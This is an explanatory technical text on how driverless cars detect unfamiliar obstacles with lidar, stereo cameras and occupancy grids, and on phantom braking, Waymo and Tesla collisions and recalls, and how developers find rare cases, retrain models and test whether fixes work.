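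When an object may be in the way but the evidence is weak, slowing gently gives the sensors more time to assess it. Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h detects an object 90 m ahead and needs one more second to determine whether it is solid. If the car holds its speed for that second, it has 62 m left but needs 69 m to stop, so it hits the object at about 35 km/h. If it slows at only 2 m/s² during that second, it has 63 m left and needs 60 m, so it can stop in time. If the object turns out to be a shadow, the car has slowed by about 7 km/h and the driver behind has had little to react to. Uber's software in Tempe also waited a second to check for false alarms, but it did not brake during that second.

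The car should respond more strongly as the evidence grows or the distance shrinks. If the object is solid and in the lane, the car should treat it like any other obstacle, whether or not it can identify the object. If the car is running out of room and still cannot tell whether the object is solid and in the lane, the choice depends on how much harm a wrong decision could cause, including the risk of being hit from behind. An object beside the road may need no braking, though the car can save the recording for developers to examine.

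A low unfamiliarity score should never cancel a response that other evidence supports. The chair that the lidar network confused with a vehicle was still a solid object on the road, and a pedestrian in the lane is familiar but in danger. *RiskWorld* (2026) describes a system that ranks objects by predicted collision risk, regardless of how unusual they are. To test the ranking, the researchers gave a planner only the objects the system had selected. Around obstacles, the selection preserved more of what the planner needed than other automatic methods did. In scenes with interacting traffic, however, some of the omitted road users would have changed the planned path. A planner should therefore use such a ranking to set priorities but still receive the full list of objects.

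## Detecting obstacles by shape and distance instead of by name

To avoid a fallen wardrobe, a car only has to detect that something solid is in its path. It doesn't have to compare the object with what a network has learned, as an anomaly score does. The same method works for a rock or a moose, so it doesn't need a list of known objects. It can fail when an object is too small, thin or dark to return a clear measurement, or when harmless matter, such as steam, registers as solid on a sensor.

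### Grouping lidar points into objects

Many of the lidar points ahead of a car come from the road. The software fits a surface to them and sets aside every point within, say, 10 cm of that surface. It then groups the remaining points, and a common method for this is DBSCAN, which counts each point's neighbours within a set radius. If a point has enough neighbours, it forms a cluster with them, and the cluster grows as the software repeats the count for each neighbour. DBSCAN treats points that don't end up in any cluster as noise.

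*ADAPT* (2025) describes a driverless forklift for construction sites that works this way. It tracks each cluster, whatever the object is, and makes an emergency stop only if a cluster overlaps the forklift's expected path. Stopping is safe for a slow forklift but less safe for a car on a motorway.

A minimum cluster size of five points would discard the cat in the earlier example, which returned about four points from 40 m away. A minimum of two would keep the cat but also keep chance pairs of points from dust.

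The software's estimate of the road surface must be accurate too. If it gets the slope wrong by 0.3 degrees, the estimated surface is 26 cm too high or too low at 50 m, so a box 20 cm high can end up entirely below it. *LOGOS* (2026) reports that lidar accuracy falls sharply for low obstacles such as kerbs and gravel because they resemble bumps in the road. Methods that fit the road square by square also become unreliable far away, where each square contains few points.

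### How many beams hit a 20 cm object

An object of width w at distance d covers an angle of about 57.3 × w/d degrees. Dividing this angle by the horizontal and vertical beam spacings separately, then multiplying the two results, gives the average number of beams that hit a square object. The table compares the lidar from the earlier examples, whose beams are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.3 degrees apart vertically, with a finer one whose beams are 0.1 degrees apart in both directions. The spacings for both lidars are assumptions, not figures for a particular product.

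| Distance | Angle covered by 20 cm | Beams, 0.2° × 0.3° | Beams, 0.1° × 0.1° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0.57° | 5.5 | 33 |
| 50 m | 0.23° | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| 100 m | 0.11° | 0.2 | 1.3 |

At 50 m, the coarser lidar's rows are further apart than the object is high, so in about a quarter of sweeps every beam passes above or below it. At 100 m, a beam hits it in about one sweep in five. If the software needs five points, the coarser lidar finds the object at about 21 m and the finer one at about 51 m. With the same delay and braking as before, a car could stop in time from about 50 km/h with the coarser lidar and about 84 km/h with the finer one.

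Combining sweeps helps, but it takes time. With the coarser lidar, a car approaching an object from 100 m away at 100 km/h collects about three points from the object in the first second, and the car travels 28 m in that time.

Lidar detects slender objects less reliably than compact ones. With a 128-beam roadside lidar, *MR-LiDAR* (2026) found that a bicycle 20 m away returned about as many points as a car 40 m away. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) calculated that an orchard robot's lidar was certain to detect a reflective strip 5 cm wide only within 3.6 m, and test results were close to that distance.

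If we treat the beams as thin lines, the coarser car lidar is certain to hit an upright pole 5 cm wide only within about 14 m. For a level chain 2 cm thick, the distance is about 4 m, because beyond that the whole chain can hang between two rows of beams. Real beams have some width and real chains sag, so the lidar may detect a few points from further away, but the clustering step may discard them as noise.

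### Measuring depth with two cameras

A pair of cameras can find solid objects without lidar. A nearby point appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and the distance is

Z = fB / s

where f is the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the cameras and s the shift in pixels. With the *Lost and Found* focal length of 2,300 pixels and cameras 30 cm apart, the shift is 13.8 pixels at 50 m and 6.9 pixels at 100 m. An error of a quarter of a pixel changes the distance by about 0.9 m at 50 m and 3.6 m at 100 m, so doubling the distance quadruples the error.

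To separate an obstacle from the road, the software checks how the shift between the two cameras' images changes from the bottom of the image upwards. The shift shrinks steadily along a flat road, because the road gets farther away, but stays constant up the face of a box. If the cameras are 1.4 m high, the top of a 20 cm box 50 m away appears against road that is 58 m away. The shifts of the box's top and the road behind it then differ by 2 pixels, or by only 1 pixel if the box is 100 m away.

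Cameras provide far more measurements. The same box covers about 85 pixels at 50 m, compared with fewer than one beam from the coarser lidar. But to calculate distance, the software must match each point in one camera's image with the same point in the other's. This is difficult with a plain white trailer, which has few distinctive points, or a fence, where many points look the same.

### Dividing the road into free, occupied and unknown cells

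An occupancy grid combines measurements over time. It divides the space around the car into cells, often 10 to 20 cm wide, and stores the probability that each is occupied. The software traces a line from the lidar to each point it detects. The cells along the line are probably free, the cell containing the point is probably occupied, and the cells behind it remain unknown. Grids can also include data from other sensors. *Inverse RL Scene Dynamics Learning for Nonlinear Predictive Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) builds its grids from lidar and radar.

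Alberto Elfes introduced these grids for robots in 1989. According to *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule* (2026), the standard version stores log-odds instead of a probability p:

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

This turns each update into an addition. If nothing is known about a cell, p is 50% and L is 0. Suppose a laser point in the cell means a 70% chance that it is occupied, and a beam passing through means a 40% chance. The first reading adds ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, to L, and the second adds ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41.

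| Reading | Change | L | Probability that the cell is occupied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0 | 50% |
| Point in the cell | +0.85 | 0.85 | 70% |
| Point in the cell | +0.85 | 1.69 | 84% |
| Beam passes through | −0.41 | 1.29 | 78% |

If the software treats a cell as occupied when the probability is above 75% (L = 1.10), it marks the cell as occupied after the second reading, and one contrary reading does not reverse that.

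Developers also limit the range of L. Without a limit, L falls to about −20 if beams pass through a cell ten times a second for five seconds. If a pedestrian then steps into the cell, the software needs 26 readings, or 2.6 seconds, to mark it as occupied. With a lower limit of −2, it needs four readings. The software makes the opposite error when it keeps cells marked as occupied after someone has left them, which blocks a clear route. *Memory-Aware Multi-Sensor Perception for Efficient and Safe Navigation in Dynamic Environments* (2026) deals with this by tracking moving obstacles and resetting the cells they leave.

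The averaging can erase thin objects. If two beams hit a chain and six pass through the same cell, L comes to −0.74 and the probability to 32%, so the chain disappears from the grid. *D-BDM* (2026) drops the probabilities on the grounds that lidar is accurate enough, and marks a cell as occupied as soon as a point lands in it. This keeps the chain, at least until later readings clear the cell, but a single stray return from dust also marks a cell as occupied.

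### Dark surfaces, overhanging loads and dust

In the formula from Mosco and colleagues, the strength of a reflection depends on reflectivity divided by distance squared. If a white box reflects 80% of the laser light and a black tyre reflects 5%, a lidar that can just detect the box at 120 m loses the tyre beyond about 30 m. Glass can be worse, because a beam that passes through a glass door and hits the wall behind it counts as evidence that the door's position is free.

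Grids that store only a flat map have difficulty with overhanging loads. The software misses a steel beam sticking out of a lorry at windscreen height if it uses only points near the road, but it treats a bridge overhead as an obstacle if it uses points at every height. It therefore has to keep all points up to the height of the car's roof, plus a margin. Measuring those heights again depends on an accurate estimate of the road surface.

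Dust causes the opposite problem, because it produces lidar points even though the car can drive through it. *Autoware in Construction* (2026) filters it out by signal strength, since dust returns are typically weak, scattered and short-lived. The software flags weak points from each lidar, keeps them while it estimates the ground, and then deletes those above the ground. A filter like this could also delete the black tyre, so a strict threshold is risky.

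Steam also drifts and thins out, so the software can wait to see whether its points persist. Waiting does not help much with a plastic bag, which can return a firm outline for as long as it lies in the lane and could be a rock, judging by shape alone. Radar may help because thin plastic reflects little, and a camera may identify the bag. The car may therefore need to know what an object is to decide whether to brake for it.

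### Phantom braking

A car that brakes for any solid object will sometimes brake when nothing is there. A path 100 m long and 2.4 m wide, divided into 20 cm squares, has 6,000 cells. At ten sweeps a second, the software checks 216 million cells an hour. If it wrongly marks one in a million as occupied, it reports 216 false obstacles an hour. Requiring the same cell to be occupied in two successive sweeps would almost eliminate these if the errors were independent, but would delay detection by 0.1 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 2.8 m. However, steam or a poor estimate of the road surface can produce the same error in many sweeps.

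The largest published set of complaints concerns driver assistance. After removing duplicates, NHTSA counted about 25,900 reports of unexpected braking in 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator. The agency identified no collisions and distinguished this fault from automatic emergency braking, a separate function.

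Some of Tesla's data matched its mid-2021 switch to cameras alone. Tesla released updates in early 2022, and complaints to the agency fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates probably helped, but publicity had also increased complaints, so the fall does not measure the improvement precisely.

In May 2026, Hyundai recalled 421,078 vehicles whose camera software could trigger emergency braking too early. The software braked for real cars ahead, but sooner than drivers expected. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026) attributes this to software "conservatively tuned" to detect imminent frontal crashes. Hyundai had received 376 reports, including four of rear-end crashes that allegedly caused four injuries.

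Radar-based systems can also react to objects outside the vehicle's lane. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* describes a November 2026 recall of more than 6,000 lorries. A software fault made the system misjudge where the radar was mounted, so it could treat slow or stationary objects in the left lane as relevant. Paccar estimated that 0.1% of the lorries had the fault, and no one had reported an injury.

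Regulators also have to balance the two errors. The US rule on automatic emergency braking in the Federal Register (2024) includes crash-avoidance tests at up to 100 km/h, along with the two false-braking tests mentioned earlier. Land Line reports that NHTSA has given carmakers two more years to comply because the technology had not advanced as much as expected.

### Poles, gates, chains and bollards

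Driverless cars have repeatedly hit poles and chains, even though these objects seem ideal for detection without labels because they are solid and hardly move. In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo after 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes. NHTSA's *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024) mentions collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles. The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reports that the agency later said several of the objects were clearly visible.

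Eight days after the investigation opened, an empty Waymo hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. Waymo recalled the software on 672 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to coincide:

- The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the driving surface.
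- The perception system gave the pole a "low damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

The second condition suggests that the system detected the pole but ignored it. The system must have registered something there to give it a score, but it apparently rated the harm from a collision as low. Such scores are useful because a car should not brake hard for a plastic bag. Waymo did not explain how the system calculates the score, and the field for the cause is marked "NR", for "not reported". The company changed both the software and the map.

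The second recall, in May 2025, covered 1,212 vehicles and addressed collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) records seven collisions that the agency had listed and nine more that Waymo disclosed. All occurred between December 2022 and December 2024, and none caused injuries. Waymo attributed them to how its system detected the object or how it responded, which does not establish whether the sensors, the software or the planner was at fault, and the report's cause field is again marked "NR".

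Waymo said that software released in November 2024 had made such collisions much less likely, but it did not eliminate them. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces an account of a Waymo in Los Angeles that stopped for a closed barrier arm in July 2025, then moved forward and touched it at 2 mph. Since the car stopped, it probably detected the arm, at least at first.

Tesla's cars, which rely on cameras alone, have had similar collisions. NHTSA examined 97 crashes involving Summon, a Level 2 feature that lets an owner move a car around a car park from a phone. The cars most often hit parking gates, parked vehicles or short bollards, according to NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026). In February 2025, after one car hit a gate arm, Tesla added a neural network that estimates which areas around the car are occupied. In November it added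 detections from a separate network, so the software no longer relied on one method. NHTSA closed the case because crashes were rare and minor. It did not publish how much either update helped.

Tesla's robotaxis have also hit such objects. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* lists a metal chain that a car touched at 6 mph, a wooden pole it backed into at 1 mph and a trailer hitch that its mirror struck at 18 mph. All 17 crashes happened with a safety monitor on board. In two of them, with a metal fence and a construction barricade, a remote operator was driving. Electrek (2026) reports that a remote operator was also driving in a later Houston collision, which the data list under "pole/tree". Counting perception failures by the type of object hit would wrongly include all three.

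In August 2026, a passenger in Austin filmed a Tesla robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat turning into a kerb extension closed off by flexible plastic posts, which had been there since early 2024. Potter's *Tesla Robotaxi Pushes Through Austin Bollards* describes how the car stopped, crept forward, paused and then pushed through. TechRadar's *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards* adds that it backed up before trying again. No one was hurt.

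The hesitation suggests that the car detected something, then either lost it, misjudged the way through or treated the posts as safe to push aside. The video alone doesn't show which of these happened, or whether a remote operator intervened. A few weeks earlier, Tesla had told investors that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents". By the rule of three, even no incidents over that distance would only rule out rates above about one per 127,000 miles.

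### Cameras alone or several sensors

The dispute over camera-only driving is partly about whether software can measure solid objects well enough from images. Cameras have the advantage in detail, with 85 pixels on a small box. The method by Varghese and colleagues finds obstacles as gaps in the road and checks their depth with a single camera, without training on strange objects. Tesla's occupancy network also lets a camera-only car look for solid objects without naming them. Phantom-braking complaints fell without a return to radar.

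Waymo's recalls also support the case for using only cameras. Its cars hit poles and chains despite having lidar, radar and cameras, and in the Phoenix alley the software probably had the measurement it needed. Adding sensors cannot correct software that gives an obstacle a low damage score. More sensors also introduce new faults, such as the software error that gave Paccar's lorries the wrong mounting position for their radar.

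The case for using several kinds of sensor is strongest when the cameras are blinded or blocked. In NHTSA's 2026 findings on Tesla's FSD in glare and dust, described earlier, the system lost track of vehicles ahead or never detected them. The Summon investigation identified two crashes in snowy car parks where snow covered the front cameras and the software did not detect the blockage. Snow can also block a lidar, but a car with several kinds of sensor in different places is less likely to lose them all at once.

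Lidar's distance error hardly grows with range, unlike that of a stereo camera pair. Electrek suspects that radar or ultrasonic sensors could have helped Tesla's robotaxis detect chains, poles and hitches. That is plausible for the pole, which the car backed into at walking pace, but less certain for the chain, because most sensors have difficulty detecting thin chains.

On balance, the evidence favours using several types of sensor to detect that something is there, especially in poor visibility. Some cars that hit poles and gates had already detected them, so the evidence does not show that using several types of sensor prevents most of these collisions. Comparing Waymo's and Tesla's crash counts cannot show this either, because Waymo has driven more than 500 times as many driverless miles as Tesla reported, on different roads and with different software. A better test would replay the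 same approaches to the same obstacles with and without the lidar and radar data, and compare the distance at which the car first commits to braking.

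## Finding rare cases, retraining and checking that the fix works

When a driverless car hits a chain that its sensors could have detected, engineers first use the car's records to work out what went wrong. They then search the fleet's recordings for similar scenes, label the objects in them, and add artificial examples if they find too few. After retraining the model, they check that it has not become worse at anything else and send the update to the fleet. Two Waymo recalls suggest that an update does not always fix the problem.

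### Searching recordings by description

A fleet records far more driving than people can watch. *OctoSense* (Bisulco, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a text search built for 59 hours of driving on Long Island and in Philadelphia. The software cuts the recordings into about 42,000 five-second windows. For each window, a vision-language model receives three images taken about 2.5 seconds apart, along with the car's speed, turning, distance travelled and local time, and writes a description of up to 150 words.

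A second model converts each description into an embedding, a long list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When someone types "police vehicle", the same model converts the query, and the software returns the windows with the closest embeddings. A common measure of closeness between two embeddings a and b is

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The search compares meanings, so a query for "animal on the road" can find a description that mentions only a deer. If each text were represented by two numbers, a query at (3, 1) would have a cosine similarity of 0.99 to a description at (2, 1) but only 0.6 to one at (1, 3).

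The instructions limit the first model to describing things that are present. Otherwise, a description containing "no pedestrians" might match a search for pedestrians. The model must also leave out anything it cannot identify with confidence. This reduces false matches but omits the objects that a perception system is most likely to miss. If a brown shape beyond the headlights could be a deer or a bush, the description should mention neither, and a search for deer will probably not find the scene.

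Short events can fall between the images. A dog in view for 1.5 seconds has a 40% chance of appearing in none of them. In the published example, every result for "police vehicle" showed one, but a single query isn't enough to tell how many police vehicles the search missed.

Mao and colleagues searched for rarity instead, so nobody had to think of a query. A language model listed the elements in existing descriptions of road scenes, and each element received a score of

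r = log((N + α) / (n + α))

where N is the number of images, n the number that contain the element and α a small constant. If 20 of 200,000 images contain geese, geese score about 9.2 (using natural logarithms). Cars that appear in 180,000 images score about 0.1. The software added up the scores in each image, with a correction for long lists. Reviewers checked the top 2,500 or so and kept 1,000. Animals were the rarest of the 14 categories of object. But this method also depends on the descriptions, so an animal that nobody wrote down adds nothing to the score.

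### Failures that nobody noticed

Engineers can search a car's logs for crashes, driver takeovers and bursts of hard braking. This search misses cases where the car passes within a metre of a dog it never detected, because the logs show only an empty road.

Selection rules can make this worse. In *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model rated the difficulty of stretches of driving from 1 to 10, using recordings from Motional, a developer of driverless cars. People reviewed the stretches that scored 5 or more and confirmed 82% as rare or difficult. An unusual object counted only if it changed how the car drove, for example by making it brake or change lane. This rule sensibly excludes a sofa lying harmlessly on the pavement, but it would also exclude cases where the car should have braked for a sofa in its lane and did not.

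Developers can search recordings for such failures after a drive. If the car first detected an object 15 m away, software can trace the object back through the recording to check whether it was visible earlier. A larger model can also process the recording without having to run in real time, using later images as well as earlier ones, and flag anything the car missed. However, if the larger model and the car's model were trained on the same labels, they may miss the same things.

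The 82% in *nuReasoning* measures precision. To estimate recall, reviewers would also have to watch some of the rejected clips. Suppose a search rejects a million clips, and reviewers find two missed hazards in a random sample of 1,000 of them. That suggests about 2,000 missed hazards, but because the estimate rests on only two, the true number could plausibly be from about 240 to 7,200.

### Labelling cases and generating more

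New labels can conflict with old ones. If engineers label sofas in new clips, they also have to find and label any sofas in the original training images. Otherwise, those older sofas still count as background.

Automatic labelling saves work but needs checking. Huang and colleagues used language models to write explanations of the car's decisions and assess how risky other actions would have been. Before correction, people agreed with 85% of the explanations and 76% of the risk assessments.

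If the recordings contain too few examples, developers can generate more. Ordinary dashcams film many rare events, but usually only from the front, and many driving models need views from several cameras. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generates the missing views. It estimates the camera's path from the video, then uses a video generator to produce five side and rear views that fit this path. The generator has to invent anything the front camera didn't film, so a model can learn from these views what is plausible but not what was really beside the car.

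The researchers retrained Alpamayo R1, one of Nvidia's driving models, using generated side views. They tested it in a simulator where its actions affected what happened next, so the results measure how it drove in simulation, not just what it recognized or what path it planned.

| Training | Average driving score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| Retrained on 10,000 random drives | 0.716 | 11.1% |
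| Random drives and rare cases with generated side views | 0.748 | 0% |
| Random drives and rare cases with real side views | 0.764 | 0% |

The generated views worked almost as well as real ones. But about 85% of the improvement from 0.534 to 0.748 came with the random drives, before the researchers added any rare cases.

The collision rates also seem to come from very few runs. Liu and colleagues describe 53 events with two runs each, but the percentages in the four reported categories fit a total of only 18 runs or events. If so, adding the rare cases reduced collisions from two to none. Even with no collisions in 18 independent runs, the true collision rate could be as high as 15%.

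### Driving models that reason in language

Some researchers hope that a model able to describe why a lane is blocked will also handle blockages that were not in its training data. The three experiments below tested this, but none used a car on a real road.

Tang and colleagues tested the paths planned by their system, HERMES. A large vision-language model examines images from eight cameras and writes a description of the hazards, a risk level and advice such as yielding or braking. A smaller model then combines this text with the images and the car's recent movement to plan the next five seconds.

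On the test portion of Waymo's dataset of rare situations, HERMES scored 7.39 out of 10, compared with 7.17 for the best of four other models. For debris and other foreign objects, it scored 7.40 and the next best model scored 7.07. On a separate set, removing the text lowered its score from 6.81 to 6.21, while removing data on the car's recent movement instead lowered it to 5.51. Tang and colleagues generated the text in advance, so the test did not include the time needed to write it.

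Huang and colleagues tested recognition and planned paths. After training on *nuReasoning*, one vision-language model correctly answered 92% of multiple-choice questions about the positions of objects, up from 41%. It still could not accurately predict where objects would go over the next five seconds. Every predicted path was, on average, more than 1 m from the true one.

For planning, they trained a model called nuVLA with and without written explanations. The score combines collisions, staying on the road, progress, comfort and similarity to the recorded drive. Training with explanations raised the score from 65.0 to 73.1 out of 100 and reduced the average distance from the recorded path from 1.94 to 1.56 m. Other road users repeated their recorded movements, so the test does not show how they would have reacted to the car or whether the car could have recovered from an error.

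The model did not write out any reasoning during this test. A version that did scored 70.2, compared with 70.9 for a similar version that did not. The explanations were therefore useful for training, but writing them out while driving did not help.

Gao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *SteerVLA*, tested a pair of driving models in a simulator. The first describes the traffic and writes a detailed instruction, such as to slow down rapidly and move slightly to the right. The second turns the instruction into a path. Together they scored 90.7 over 220 routes, compared with 85.9 for SimLingo, the driving model that often hit groups of pedestrians in *Fail2Drive*. On 11 kinds of rare scenario, including roadworks and accidents, they led by 8.0 points. Of the overall 4.8-point lead, 2.9 points came from splitting the work between two models and 1.9 from more detailed language labels.

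### Reasoning time and stopping distance

A model that takes longer to reason leaves less room to brake. The table shows how far a car travels while each model produces one plan. The models ran on different graphics cards, so their times do not show which model is more efficient.

| Model | Time per plan | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuVLA, no written reasoning | 0.20 s | 3 m | 6 m |
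| nuVLA, written reasoning | 1.71 s | 24 m | 48 m |
| SteerVLA | 2.51 s | 35 m | 70 m |

With the half-second delay assumed earlier, a car needs 21 m to stop from 50 km/h and 69 m from 100 km/h. SteerVLA takes so long to produce a plan that, at either speed, the car would travel farther than this before it began to brake. In the simulator, it produced a new plan for every 50 milliseconds of driving, so the simulation must have paused while it ran. Gao and colleagues did not try to make the model faster, but they expect standard techniques to reduce the delay.

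Slow reasoning can still help with distant hazards. A car travelling at 50 km/h takes almost 11 seconds to reach roadworks 150 m ahead, which leaves time to choose another lane. If a child runs out 15 m ahead, the car needs a faster system that can brake without waiting for a written explanation. A sensible design would let the slow model lower the car's speed or change its route but never delay emergency braking.

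### When retraining makes a model forget

Retraining changes the same network weights that store what the model learned earlier, so training it on new cases can make it worse at others. ReCogDrive-8B, which missed rocks and kerbs in the April 2026 study by Mao and colleagues, had about three quarters of the original model's recall in rare scenes.

LoRA, a common way to limit forgetting, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Mao and colleagues used LoRA to train six models on driving data from 15 sources. All six became worse at listing important objects, and their recall fell to between 43% and 71% of its original level.

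The researchers then built an alternative, the Driving Expert Adapter, which also leaves the original weights unchanged. It chooses among several small add-on modules according to the scene and adds learned prompts that suit the question. The table compares the methods on one model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

| Training method | Recall of important objects | Score on traffic questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 36.8 | 28.7 |
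| Retraining all weights | 23.6 | 35.4 |
| LoRA | 23.8 | 22.3 |
| Driving Expert Adapter | 29.0 | 41.0 |

The adapter gave the best answers about traffic and forgot the least, but the model still lost about a fifth of its recall.

These results concern recognition in still images, not driving. The test may also overstate the loss, because the models had to list objects without being asked about any particular one. A model trained on driving may still recognise a rock but have learned to mention only vehicles and traffic lights. Asking it directly whether there is a rock in the road would help show whether it has lost the ability to recognise rocks or only stopped mentioning them.

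Before releasing an update, developers run regression tests, which check whether the new software fails in cases that the old version handled. The total number of failures can fall even if the update causes new ones. Suppose the old version failed in 50 of 1,000 recorded cases and the new one fails in 40. The update may have fixed 10 cases and broken none, or fixed 30 and broken 20. If the 20 new failures all involve children, the update is probably more dangerous than the old version.

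When the researchers in the *OpenLongTail* experiment added rare cases from Waymo's dataset, again with generated side views, the score for uncommon vehicles rose from 0.717 to 0.765. The score for complex junctions fell from 0.747 to 0.699, and the average did not change. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to a shortage of certain junction scenes in the added data, such as those where a person directs traffic.

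Engineers also need to keep some examples of the original failure out of the training data. Otherwise, they cannot tell whether the model has learned to detect chains in general or only the chains in the recordings it was trained on.

### The flood recall

In May 2026, Waymo recalled up to 3,791 vehicles after one of its cars entered a flooded road. The company then paused service in several cities.

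The reported problem, driving into water, may not be a perception failure. The car may have failed to detect the water, underestimated its depth, or judged the depth correctly but had no suitable rule for stopping. Engineers would need better sensing or training data to fix the first two faults and a change to the planner to fix the third.

Floods are hard to detect with methods that look for solid shapes, because standing water is flat. Smooth water can reflect laser pulses away from the car, leaving a gap in the lidar data, while a camera may record a reflection of the sky. Neither sensor measures the water's depth directly. A car with an accurate elevation map could estimate the depth, because the surface of still water is level. If the water's edge is at a point 12.4 m above sea level and the road dips to 12.0 m, the water is about 40 cm deep at the lowest point.

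Pausing service during floods narrows the operational design domain, so it can prevent further incidents before engineers have enough examples to retrain the software. But cars parked during floods provide no evidence of how well the new software handles flooded roads.

### The school-bus recall

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop sign extended, because children may be crossing. Waymo recalled its software in 2025 because its cars had passed stopped school buses. Most of the reported incidents happened after the fix, so in November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query to examine whether the fix was adequate (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*).

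Here too, the reported problem is the cars' behaviour, which could have several causes. The software may have missed the extended sign or labelled the vehicle as an ordinary bus. It may also have recognised everything correctly and still planned to pass. In that case, adding thousands of labelled stop signs to the training data would not fix the planner.

The incidents after the update show that it did not eliminate the problem, but it may still have reduced the failure rate. Suppose a fleet met 2,000 stopped school buses before an update and wrongly passed 10 of them, then met 10,000 afterwards and passed 20. Two thirds of the incidents would have happened after the update, even though the failure rate fell from 0.5% to 0.2%. Closer attention from schools and the press could also increase the number of reports. To judge the update, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped school buses the cars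 met before and after it.

### How many encounters show that a fix works

The rule of three gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a run without failures. Showing that an update has improved an already low rate usually takes more data. To compare a failure rate p₁ before the update with a rate p₂ after it, a developer needs roughly

n = 7.8 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

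encounters with each version. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, with a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. If the update halves the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, n is about 4,700. If it cuts the rate to 0.1%, n is about 1,100, because a larger improvement is easier to detect.

The distance required depends on how often cars meet the hazard. If a car meets a stopped school bus once every 5,000 miles, reaching 4,700 encounters takes about 24 million miles. If it meets a flooded road once every million miles, the same number takes 4.7 billion miles, more than 20 times the driverless distance Waymo had covered by August 2026. Developers therefore have to rely mainly on simulation and staged tests for floods, and these tests are useful only if they reproduce how real water affects the sensors.

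Showing that a fix has failed takes far fewer encounters than showing that it works. Suppose a developer expects its updated cars to wrongly pass no more than one in 10,000 stopped buses, and they wrongly pass three of the next 1,000. If that expectation were correct, the chance of three or more failures would be at most about 1 in 6,500. The developer would have good reason to withdraw the update or restrict the service without waiting for thousands more encounters.
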